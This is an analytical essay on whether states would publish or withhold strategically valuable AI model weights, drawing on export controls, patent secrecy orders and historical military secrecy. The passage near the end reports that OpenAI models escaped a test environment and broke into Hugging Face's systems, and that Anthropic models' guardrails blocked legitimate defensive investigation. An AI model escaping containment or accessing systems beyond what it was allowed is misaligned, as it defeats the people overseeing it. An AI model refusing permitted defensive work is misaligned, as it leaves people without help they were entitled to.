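# Would governments release strategically valuable AI models? The record of technology secrecy

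## What releasing an AI model means, and who decides

A strategically valuable AI model is one that gives the state controlling it a military, intelligence or economic advantage over states without an equivalent. A government that owns such a model, or has power over the company that built it, must decide who may use it. It can keep the model for its own agencies, give a few partners access, allow a company to sell access, or let anyone download a copy. Governments faced similar choices over nuclear weapons, codebreaking, industrial machinery, jet engines and satellite navigation, and their record is the nearest thing to evidence of what they would do with AI. Unlike most of those technologies, an AI model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

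### Weights, and what a holder of them can do

The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. The trained weights determine how the model turns a question into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the file avoids that cost and can run the same model, given enough computing power.

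An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but the developer usually keeps the training data and much of the code private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses the difference because outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without those parts. A rival state that downloads a published model therefore gets a finished product but only some of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

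According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI systems, a holder of the weights can remove the safety mechanisms, combine the model with others, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into a system that acts on its own, and pass the result on. The holder can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on new examples to suit a new purpose. The holder can do all of this without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

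Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. While the Biden administration was still considering its policy on open models, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from this that American limits on chip sales may hold China back less if Chinese developers can start from models American firms have already trained.

The need for computing power limits who benefits. Some open-weight models run on a personal device, but the largest need specialised hardware and skilled staff. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights. Their conclusion offers some reassurance to a police force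 worried about petty criminals, but none to a defence ministry, because its main rivals are the best-resourced actors.

### Why publication cannot be undone

Most people who use AI have hosted access. They reach the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on the provider's computers, so the provider can watch for abuse, limit how much a customer uses, cut a customer off, fix a fault for everyone at once or shut the model down. A government with authority over the provider can order it to do any of these things.

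Once somebody downloads the weights, the provider loses all those powers over that copy. Websites that distribute models can take a file down, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as a real obstacle for casual users. It does little to stop determined users, who can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. Licence terms are also a weak restraint. Özcan and colleagues cite the American company Meta, whose licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but Chinese military users allegedly adapted the models anyway.

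Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but nobody can close an open one. Government officials who are unsure what a model is worth therefore have a reason to wait, though waiting puts them at a disadvantage if a rival publishes first and the world builds on the rival's model.

Even a withheld model can be stolen or imitated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Hosted access also leaks a model's capabilities, though more slowly. Through distillation, a developer can train a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" using only the teacher's answers.

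### Six outcomes, from secret to public

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposes six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed through hosted and API access to downloadable and fully open. These levels describe what a user can do with a model, but a state also cares who the user is, above all whether the user is foreign, and whether the model is the best the state has. The order below accounts for both concerns.

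| Outcome | Who can use the model | Who has the weights | Can the state take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret state use | The state's own agencies | The state, or a contractor | The question does not arise |
| Selective transfer | Chosen allies or customers | The provider, and sometimes the recipients | Yes, unless the recipients have the file |
| Hosted access at home | Users inside the country | The provider | Yes |
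| Hosted access worldwide | Any customer the provider accepts | The provider | Yes |
| Publication of an older model | Anyone | Anyone | No, but the newest model stays under control |
| Publication of the leading model | Anyone | Anyone | No |

The important difference is between the fourth row and the fifth, where the outcome becomes permanent. Selective transfer fits this order less neatly than the others because its permanence depends on how the model is shared. An ally that uses a model over a hosted connection can lose access overnight, but one that receives the file keeps it permanently, and the state that supplied it then relies on the ally's security as well as its own.

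Events in summer 2026 showed how freely a government can move a hosted model along this scale. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the National Law Review, the department exempted certain "trusted partners" two weeks later, and access to Fable returned on 1 July, while Mythos stayed with approved American institutions. These changes took less than three weeks and were possible because the weights had never left the company's control.

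Publishing a weaker model is similar to the fifth outcome, publishing an older one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this in August 2025 when it released two models under the name gpt-oss, its first open weights since 2019, while continuing to sell its strongest models as a hosted service. Developers who want outsiders to build on their work can partly achieve this by releasing a weaker model, without giving up their lead, and a government could do the same.

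The nearest recent example of the sixth outcome is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When it launched in July 2026, it overtook the leading American models on a major coding leaderboard, and Moonshot promised to release the full weights within days. By September it was one of the established open-weight models. A coding leaderboard measures only one skill, so this was not quite a case of a state's rival publishing the best model in the world.

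Secret state use has no comparable example, for the obvious reason that it leaves no public record while it lasts.

### Who holds the frontier models

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. In late 2026, private firms hold the known ones, nearly all of them in the United States and China. According to a Stanford University count cited by the National Law Review, American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese organisations released 35, and no other country produced more than eight. The Review also puts the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI at roughly 90 per cent.

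The leading American models are closed, and customers use them through an API that the developer can cut off, while most leading Chinese models are open-weight. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the capable open-weight models. It adds that such models generally trail the best closed American ones, by months on recent estimates.

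On 16 November 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba launched its flagship model Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Earlier flagships in the Qwen series had come with their weights. Alibaba claims that the model beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, and The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* adds that the company promised smaller versions of the series soon. The world's most prolific publisher of open weights has thus held back the model it considers its best. One launch does not establish a trend, but it is no longer safe to assume that the top Chinese models are open.

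### Publishing a model and letting one be published

Because companies hold the models, whether governments would release them is two questions, which debates tend to conflate. The first is whether a government would publish a model it owns (voluntary release). The second is whether it would let a private owner publish or sell a model when it could stop the owner (permitted release).

Permitted release is much easier to get than voluntary release, which requires an official to propose it, defend it against the security services and sign it. A permitted release only requires that nobody intervenes, and officials may let it happen because they see a benefit, because a company lobbied them, or because they were slow to notice. A release counts as permitted only if the state had the means to prevent it. If the law gave the government no such power, the release is poor evidence of what the government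 wanted.

China shows how the meaning of a release can change. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judge that government support contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open-weight models, and warn that this support is not guaranteed to continue. In July 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cited a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, Z.AI and ByteDance to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by banning public release. Since that meeting, it has been harder to attribute a Chinese release to official inattention. If a company publishes a model's weights after a ministry has discussed a ban, the state has probably chosen to allow it.

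Governments are not behind every closed model. Firms that sell hosted access have a commercial reason to keep the model file to themselves, and American companies were doing so well before the Commerce Department took an interest. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, discuss Alibaba's change of course alongside a draft Chinese rule that could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models, but they report no order to the company. Alibaba may have been anticipating the rule, protecting its sales, or both.

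### Two claims, and how to test them

There are two opposed views of how states treat valuable technology. One is that the greater the advantage a technology gives a state, the more tightly its government controls it. The other is that states let valuable technology spread when doing so brings them sales or influence over what the rest of the world uses.

Both views have advocates in the AI debate. Charles Li, an analyst whom Ding and Anderson interviewed, takes the first view of China. He says that as the country's models close the gap in cyber capability, Beijing increasingly regards that capability as a strategic asset that needs tighter export controls. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published takes the second view of the United States, arguing that American leadership depends more on an open ecosystem reaching every sector of the economy than on any single frontier model. Microsoft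 rents out computers on which customers run such models, so it has a stake in the answer. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that rules penalising open weights at home would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Arguments of this kind are about what a government ought to allow, so they are weaker evidence of what it will allow, and weaker still of whether it would publish a model of its own.

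Past behaviour offers a check on both views through a base rate, which is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. Suppose a commuter leaves an umbrella on a train and wonders whether it will come back. Last year the lost-property office took in 200 umbrellas and returned 40, so the base rate is 20 per cent. But this umbrella has a name and telephone number on the handle, and the office returned 15 of the 20 umbrellas labelled like that, or 75 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they use different reference classes, the sets of past cases chosen as comparable.

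The same difficulty arises with technology secrecy, where there are far fewer cases and no two are much alike. An AI model can be compared to a weapon, a cipher machine, an industrial product or a piece of software, and each comparison points to different past cases. The definition of the outcome matters as much as the choice of cases. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that in 20 past cases a government published its own technology once and let a private owner sell or publish in seven others. The release rate is 5 per cent if only voluntary release counts, and 40 per cent if permitted release counts as well. Any such count also leaves out technologies whose existence governments have kept secret, which makes states look more open than they are.

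## What a government gains and loses by keeping a technology to itself

A state that alone holds a valuable technology has an advantage until its rivals have an equivalent. To keep that advantage, it must guard the secret and give up the benefits of publication, such as users abroad, goodwill from allies and free help from outsiders. How a government weighs the advantage against these losses largely determines whether it uses the technology in secret, publishes it or does something in between.

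### What withholding protects

Some military capabilities, unlike a new tank, lose their value once an enemy learns of them. An enemy that learns how someone is breaking into its computers, for example, can repair the flaw. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them harder to find. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the capability. An AI model that finds unknown flaws in software could lose its value in the same way, because a rival running the same model could find and repair the flaws in its own systems.

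Withholding a model also keeps rivals from saving the cost of training their own. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, wrote in *Geopolitical Considerations* that hostile states with the weights of American models could spend the money saved on other things, study how the models work, and adapt them for tasks such as target recognition or controlling drone swarms. The agency admitted, however, that nobody knew how much open models added to these countries' military research.

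A state that controls access to a technology can also use that access to bargain. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who defined dependence as the part of a country's well-being that its trading partners can take away. Before the Second World War, Japan relied on the United States for 80 per cent of its oil, so the American embargo of 1941 hit its armed forces hard. A government with authority over the provider of a hosted model has similar leverage, which it loses if the provider publishes the weights.

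Finally, control keeps a technology from criminals, terrorists and hostile hackers. OpenAI told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers using its GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models, and that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, but the technical point is sound.

### What secrecy costs, and what publication brings

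Keeping a technology secret requires spending on security. It also often prevents the people who need the technology from learning what it can do, because governments protect their most sensitive programmes by limiting who may know about them. Green and Long report that even in classified American war games, players may hear only that a secret system exists and will work. One wargamer called such systems "magic pixie dust". Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon may perform badly in battle if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions.

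Secrecy limited what Germany gained from radar. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s and shared nothing with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off. According to Ding and Dafoe, Germany had the better radar at first, but Britain built its sets into a working air defence system.

Publication also has benefits. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) notes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. He also expects outsiders to be particularly useful in checking safety. Developers get much more feedback on a system's capability than on its safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

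A firm can give software away and still make money by charging for support, and Brookings cites Linux and Android as open systems that sustain profitable businesses. Companies that publish AI models sell hosting and custom versions, although investors have so far put far more money into OpenAI and Anthropic. The larger gain for the state may be influence. The NTIA expected that foreign developers who could use American open models would have less reason to build their own or adopt a rival's. It also expected open models to strengthen ties with partners that support open AI, including South Korea, Taiwan, France and Poland.

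### A rule for the decision

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A government should withhold a technology if

(v − c) × L + M > R

where

- v is the monthly value of exclusivity, meaning what the state gains each month from having something its rivals lack;
- c is the monthly cost of secrecy, including the security itself and the lost usefulness of a technology that few people may touch;
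- L is the exclusivity period in months;
- M is the expected harm from misuse if the state publishes, meaning the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability;
- R is the gain from publishing first, through adoption, influence over standards, goodwill and outside improvements.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities on a common scale. Let v be 10, c be 2, M be 0 and R be 100. If rivals need 48 months to catch up, withholding is worth (10 − 2) × 48 = 384, far more than R, so the state keeps the technology to itself. If they need only four months, withholding is worth 32 and the state publishes. The two choices are equal at 12.5 months. Only L differs between these cases, so a government's estimate of L can be enough to determine whether it publishes.

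The risk of misuse can make withholding the better choice. With a four-month lead, an expected harm of 70 raises the value of withholding from 32 to 102, slightly more than the value of publishing. But M should include only the harm that publication adds. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, terrorists will soon have one anyway, and withholding prevents only the harm they could do in the meantime. A short lead therefore weakens the case for secrecy by reducing both the advantage secrecy gives and the harm it can prevent.

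### Selling access, or publishing later

The rule compares only secrecy and publication, but hosted access provides some of the benefits of each. Suppose selling access worldwide brings in 80 of the 100 units that publication would, and lowers v from 10 to 8 because foreign customers also benefit from the model and some train imitations on its answers. With M still at zero, the choices compare as follows.

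| Exclusivity period | Secret use | Hosted access worldwide | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 | 98 | 100 |
| 4 months | 32 | 104 | 100 |
| 12 months | 96 | 152 | 100 |
| 48 months | 384 | 368 | 100 |

On these numbers, hosted access is the best choice for any lead between about three and forty months, with publication better for shorter leads and complete secrecy better for longer ones. Including misuse would further weaken the case for publication, since a provider can police the use of a hosted model. Nuclear weapons designs and cipher machines had no real equivalent of hosted access, so a government that refused to publish those may still let a company sell the use of an AI model.

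A state can also delay publication. With a four-month lead, it could keep the technology for three months, gaining 24, and then publish just before its rival catches up, gaining the full 100. The total of 124 is higher than for any other choice. The plan depends on the state knowing when its rival will catch up, because if the rival publishes first, the state loses the 100. A safer version is to publish last year's model while selling this year's.

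### Why a follower may publish what a leader would keep

A state whose main rival already has a better model gains little from secrecy. Keeping its own model secret denies that rival nothing, though it may preserve an advantage over weaker states. If v is 1 for the follower and c stays at 2, each month of secrecy loses one unit. Unless the expected harm from misuse is large, the follower should publish no matter how long it could keep the model secret. Publishing also hurts the leader by giving its customers a free alternative.

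China's record shows how much a follower can gain by releasing its models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that developers had built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. The article concedes that downloads do not amount to revenue or business use, so these figures are better evidence of reach than of profit.

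A leader that publishes its work loses some of its lead as well as sales. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them can work close to the frontier. The leader then cannot pause without being overtaken. For example, a developer that needs six months to make a finished system safe can take that time if it has a comfortable lead, but in a close race it may lose first place by doing so. His argument also implies that followers can expect only limited gains from openness, because sharing algorithms favours whoever has the most chips.

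This asymmetry means that a state's past openness is a poor guide to what it will do once its position changes. A follower that catches up has something to protect, so its v rises. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max fits that pattern, though it may have been purely commercial.

### What makes a technology strategic

The value of exclusivity is the hardest number in the rule to estimate. Ding and Dafoe offer a way to think about it, in which a technology's strategic level is the product of three factors:

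strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the technology's economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect on others that a firm or a branch of the armed forces ignores when making decisions. Nationalization here means how far that effect benefits or harms one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership. Because the factors multiply, a technology that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to American infantry, but almost any country can make or buy something like it. Basic scientific research creates large benefits that firms cannot capture, but those benefits spread to everyone. Jet engines score highly on all three factors.

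Governments interfere with private owners because of the externality factor. A company deciding whether to publish a model considers its own revenue and reputation, but has little reason to consider how the release would help a foreign army. Both v and M are therefore smaller in the company's version of the rule than in the government's.

Ding and Dafoe distinguish three ways in which a technology becomes strategic, each with different implications for release. Some technologies have high barriers to entry because experience and investment build on themselves, so leads last a long time. Others, such as electricity and railways, improve the whole economy, which is a reason to spread them widely at home. A third group, such as oil and computer chips, creates dependence on a few suppliers, who gain bargaining power. AI has all three features, but Ding and Dafoe judge the second most important.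 They doubted that advanced armed forces could keep a long lead in applications that draw directly on open civilian research, such as image recognition, but expected leads to last longer where AI has to work inside a complex weapon.

They wrote before the current generation of models. The high cost of training these models is a barrier to entry of the first kind, and publishing the weights removes much of that barrier for everyone else.

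A technology can also lose its strategic value. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States protected its supercomputer makers more actively than its steel industry, although the steel market was far larger. Each generation of supercomputers depended on experience with the last, while steelmaking had become standardised and spread easily. The rule above treats v as constant, but for a maturing technology v falls every month, so a long period of secrecy is worth less than the multiplication suggests.

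The framework describes how governments ought to identify strategic assets, but according to the paper that proposed it, American officials often did this badly. In 1986 the United States treated its entire machine tool industry as strategic, including standard products that several countries could supply. A national panel set up in 1990 to list critical technologies published no criteria and left the choice to 13 people. Such officials may protect the wrong assets and overlook strategic ones, so their behaviour will follow the framework only loosely.

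### Showing a capability without giving it away

Secrecy also undermines deterrence, because a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that, in long peacetime competition, a state will sometimes reveal a secret capability for this reason. The decision depends on how easily the state could replace the capability and how quickly the adversary could counter it.

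The choice between hiding and revealing a capability is clear at two extremes. If the capability is unique and the enemy could counter it cheaply, the state hides it. According to East German intelligence, the United States did this in the early 1980s with CANOPY WING, a programme for disrupting Soviet military command systems. If the state has alternatives and the enemy would be slow to respond, it loses little by revealing the capability. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

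By the 1980s the United States had regained much of its ability to find Soviet submarines, and its admirals began to discuss it openly in Congress. Long explains in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast episode, that the Americans had become confident that the Soviets could not build truly quiet submarines even if they knew about the problem. Revealing a capability is less useful in a crisis, he says, because the enemy can back down, repair its weaknesses and return two years later.

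These disclosures all fell short of publication. The United States let the Soviets know it could find their submarines but did not give them the means to do the same. Holmes argues more generally that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding the technical data. The Americans apparently went further with stealth aircraft and fed Soviet intelligence false details about how the technology worked.

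An AI developer can easily show that it has a powerful model without handing over the weights. It can publish test results, stage a demonstration or sell hosted access, any of which may impress a rival. The need to deter rivals therefore gives governments a reason to reveal that they have powerful models, but almost no reason to publish one.

### Why governments might close frontier models

The case for expecting closure starts from the damage a model could do, which makes M in the rule very large. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states spread technologies that favour defenders and withhold those that would let attackers cause a catastrophe. It places advanced AI in the second group. An engineered virus can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment. The operators of power grids and water systems may leave known software flaws unrepaired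 for years, because the systems have to keep running or the original supplier has gone out of business.

They also describe how L could become very long. If AI systems took over AI research, a state with a small lead might widen it quickly and keep it for years. Governments that believed this would guard their models much as they guard weapons. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has already suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

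Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a national project. They argue that satellites would spot it and that China would sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. Their plan relies on mutual deterrence and on keeping dangerous models from terrorists. Neither they nor the supporters of a national project would publish the most capable weights, though the two camps disagree about almost everything else.

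Defenders need capable models too, which weakens this case. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Brookings recounts that when the company tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, the models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work because it resembled an attack. Hugging Face made progress only with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. A government could solve this problem by giving trusted defenders hosted access with fewer restrictions, so the episode is stronger evidence against rigid guardrails than for publication.

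A more serious weakness of the argument for closure is that one state cannot keep frontier models closed by itself. If a rival publishes a comparable model, the state loses its lead and the harm it wanted to prevent happens anyway. The argument is therefore much more useful for predicting what a state with a long lead will do than what one of several states only months apart will do.

### Why governments might favour openness

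Supporters of openness argue that most governments, universities and small companies will never be able to train a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to depend on a hosted one, so they will build on whatever is open. Just Security concludes that if American developers stopped publishing, China would lose little, would supply the world's open AI, and would hold much of the influence over technical standards and security.

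A weaker model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, can also win users, but only while it can compete with other open-weight models. As open-weight models from other countries approach the frontier, a state that wants to compete has to publish a model closer to the one it wanted to keep.

The other alternative is hosted access, which works poorly for some uses. A rescue drone cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre, or stop working when the connection fails. Foreign governments also have a political objection, because the supplier can switch the service off, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026. Bostrom observes that a developer's openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can reverse it. By the same logic, published weights reassure a foreign buyer because nobody can take them back. A supplier could offer close allies the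 same assurance by giving them the weights privately, but it would then have to trust every ally to keep the weights safe.

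## How states stop private owners from publishing

American law, which is the best documented, lets officials stop a company from publishing a technology through secrecy orders on patent applications, export licensing and court injunctions. Lawmakers and judges developed these tools for weapons and newspapers, and each has gaps when applied to model weights. The gaps matter when counting how often governments have permitted releases, because a release counts as permitted only if officials could have stopped it.

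### Secrecy orders on patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for describing the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. Publishing that description is a problem if the invention is a weapon. Congress let the US Patent Office keep applications for such inventions secret near the end of the First World War and again from 1940. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended the power into peacetime.

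*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes the procedure for keeping patent applications secret. Patent Office staff screen each application against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the relevant government agency. If the agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office imposes a secrecy order. The current list is classified, and the last readable version, from 1971, includes solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons, so an inventor may not know that an order is coming.

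The order delays the patent and forbids anyone who knows of the invention, including the inventor, to disclose it. Offenders risk fines, prison and the loss of the patent. Some orders are milder. The lightest type bans export but allows disclosure for ordinary business, while the heaviest treats the application as classified, according to *Invention Secrecy*, a collection of records kept by the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors government secrecy.

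An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times by stating that the national interest still requires it. An inventor can petition to have the order lifted. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Patent Office forwards the petition to the appropriate defence agency for a decision, so the military usually reviews its own decision. An inventor who loses can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Act also provides a right to compensation, but a 1980 congressional report quoted by Nestor called that right "more illusory than real". Two inventors who sued the US Air Force over an order settled in 2015 for $63,000.

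The Patent Office reports how many orders it imposes and lifts. The table's figures for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, and those for earlier years come from an older edition. The last column shows the number of orders lifted during a year divided by the number in force at the start of that year.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end | Share lifted |
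|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 121 | 20 | 5,680 | 0.36% |
| 2017 | 132 | 28 | 5,784 | 0.49% |
| 2018 | 85 | 77 | 5,792 | 1.33% |
| 2019 | 88 | 2 | 5,878 | 0.03% |
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 0.14% |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 0% |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 0.10% |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 0.45% |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0.65% |

Over these nine years the government imposed 1,100 orders and lifted 208. On average it lifted about 0.4 per cent of the existing orders each year. At that rate, half of today's orders would still be in force after 170 years.

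Very few applications become secret. The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports 1,171 secrecy orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. The number of new orders nearly tripled in 2024, but if inventors filed as many applications that year as the annual average for 2005 to 2015, the share was still only about one in 1,500.

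Private inventors, meaning those who neither work for the government nor hold a contract with it, received 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018, but only 76 of the 674 between 2020 and 2024, and none of the 356 in 2024. The recent rise therefore comes from inventions that the government made or paid for. The figures suggest that the government seldom interferes with private inventions and almost never releases its own secrets, but they don't include firms that avoided the risk of an order by not applying for a patent.

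The Act's main weakness is that screening begins only when somebody files a patent application. Even an inventor who wants a patent can sometimes disclose the invention first and file within a year. Nestor argues that a patent law reform that took effect in 2013 widened these exceptions, especially for disclosures abroad, so a secrecy order may arrive after the information is public. An AI company can publish a model's weights without applying for a patent. The Act might apply to a new training method that the company wanted to patent, but it doesn't let the government stop the company from releasing the weights.

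### What wartime secrecy did to invention

Gross estimates that the government issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one patent application in 25, some 200 times the recent rate. At the height of the war, it made more than half of the applications secret in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

Imposing an order was much easier than lifting one. Four agencies reviewed the applications, and the Patent Office issued an order as soon as any one of them recommended it. Lifting an order early required all four to agree, which could take two to six months, and an account from 1945 described a natural tendency to "play it safe". After the war, the government cancelled nearly all the orders at once, effective 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions. Governments can therefore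 release secrets in bulk, but this one did so only when the end of a world war removed the reason for keeping them.

The mass cancellation also let Gross measure the effects of secrecy, because an invention filed in 1940 could spend five years under an order, while one filed in early 1945 spent only months. From wartime records he identified 8,475 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out patents from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because they stayed secret for much longer. He compared the secret patents with others from the same technical class and year, and checked whether those filed earlier, and so kept secret for longer, had less influence on later inventions. As a further check, he used 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but had not restricted.

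Longer secrecy reduced later invention, at least for firms outside the government's main wartime research programme. Their secret patents filed in 1945, which stayed secret for less time, were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the difference between those years in the comparison group. Gross found no such effect for the programme's contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. Secrecy mostly delayed later invention. Inventors who filed three or four years later built less on the long-secret patents, but the gap then faded.

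The effect on the firms lasted longer, until at least 1960. Firms with a high share of secret applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it. Small firms and those without a government customer reacted most strongly. Some firms may have kept inventing in secret, but Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

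To study sales, Gross searched five product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patents filed during the war. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. The evidence covers only one company, and other firms may have sold substitutes for the missing products.

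The policy also seems to have kept the inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. This test covers only printed text, so it would miss anything spies took. The results also help to specify c, the cost of secrecy in the rule for withholding a technology. That cost includes delays to other people's inventions as well as guards and safes.

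The US government has considered keeping patent applications secret for commercial reasons too. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on whether to do this for economically significant applications, so that foreign competitors could not exploit them. Firms and lobby groups replied that secrecy would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the American patent system.

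### Export licences and the exception for published material

Export controls apply whether or not anyone has filed a patent application. The US Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence, and a company that sends them abroad without one breaks the law. The department can also tell a single company privately, in what officials call an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire explains that the rules can also apply inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California can require the same licence as sending it overseas.

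These powers work quickly on a hosted model. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that, after the department's letter of June 2026, Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The legal basis for such an order is less clear. A foreign customer of a hosted model receives its answers but not its weights, so lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether anything has been exported.

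The department's regulations do not cover unclassified technology or most software once the owner has made it available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research, meaning scientific work that researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. Without these exceptions, a university might need a licence to let a foreign student attend a seminar.

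A company needs a licence to send the weights of a controlled model to one customer in Singapore. Under the exception, if it posts the same file on a public website, where that customer and everyone else can download it, the file counts as published and the controls no longer apply. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. McGuire says that the Trump administration does not enforce those controls. The research exception helps a closed model much less, because a company that guards its weights for commercial reasons is not doing fundamental research in this sense.

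American export law gives the government the most power over hosted access, which it can cut off later, and the least over publication, which is permanent. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, the government had no obvious export power to stop it, so its inaction is weak evidence of what it wanted. Its decision to let American companies sell access to their best models abroad is better evidence.

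The Commerce Department could try to narrow the exception, which is in its own regulations. In 2024, NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* listed several ways to control open models, including a ban on wide distribution, export controls on published weights, and a staged release that starts with a small group and widens as evidence of safety accumulates. The agency warned that restrictions might push investment and talent to other countries. Just Security adds that export controls on an open model would force the developer to check its users' identities, which would end open access. Khawam is more hopeful about export controls, but only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

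### Can a court forbid publication?

A government can also ask a court to block a publication in advance. Lawyers call this prior restraint, and American judges are very reluctant to allow it because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. It held that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a ban.

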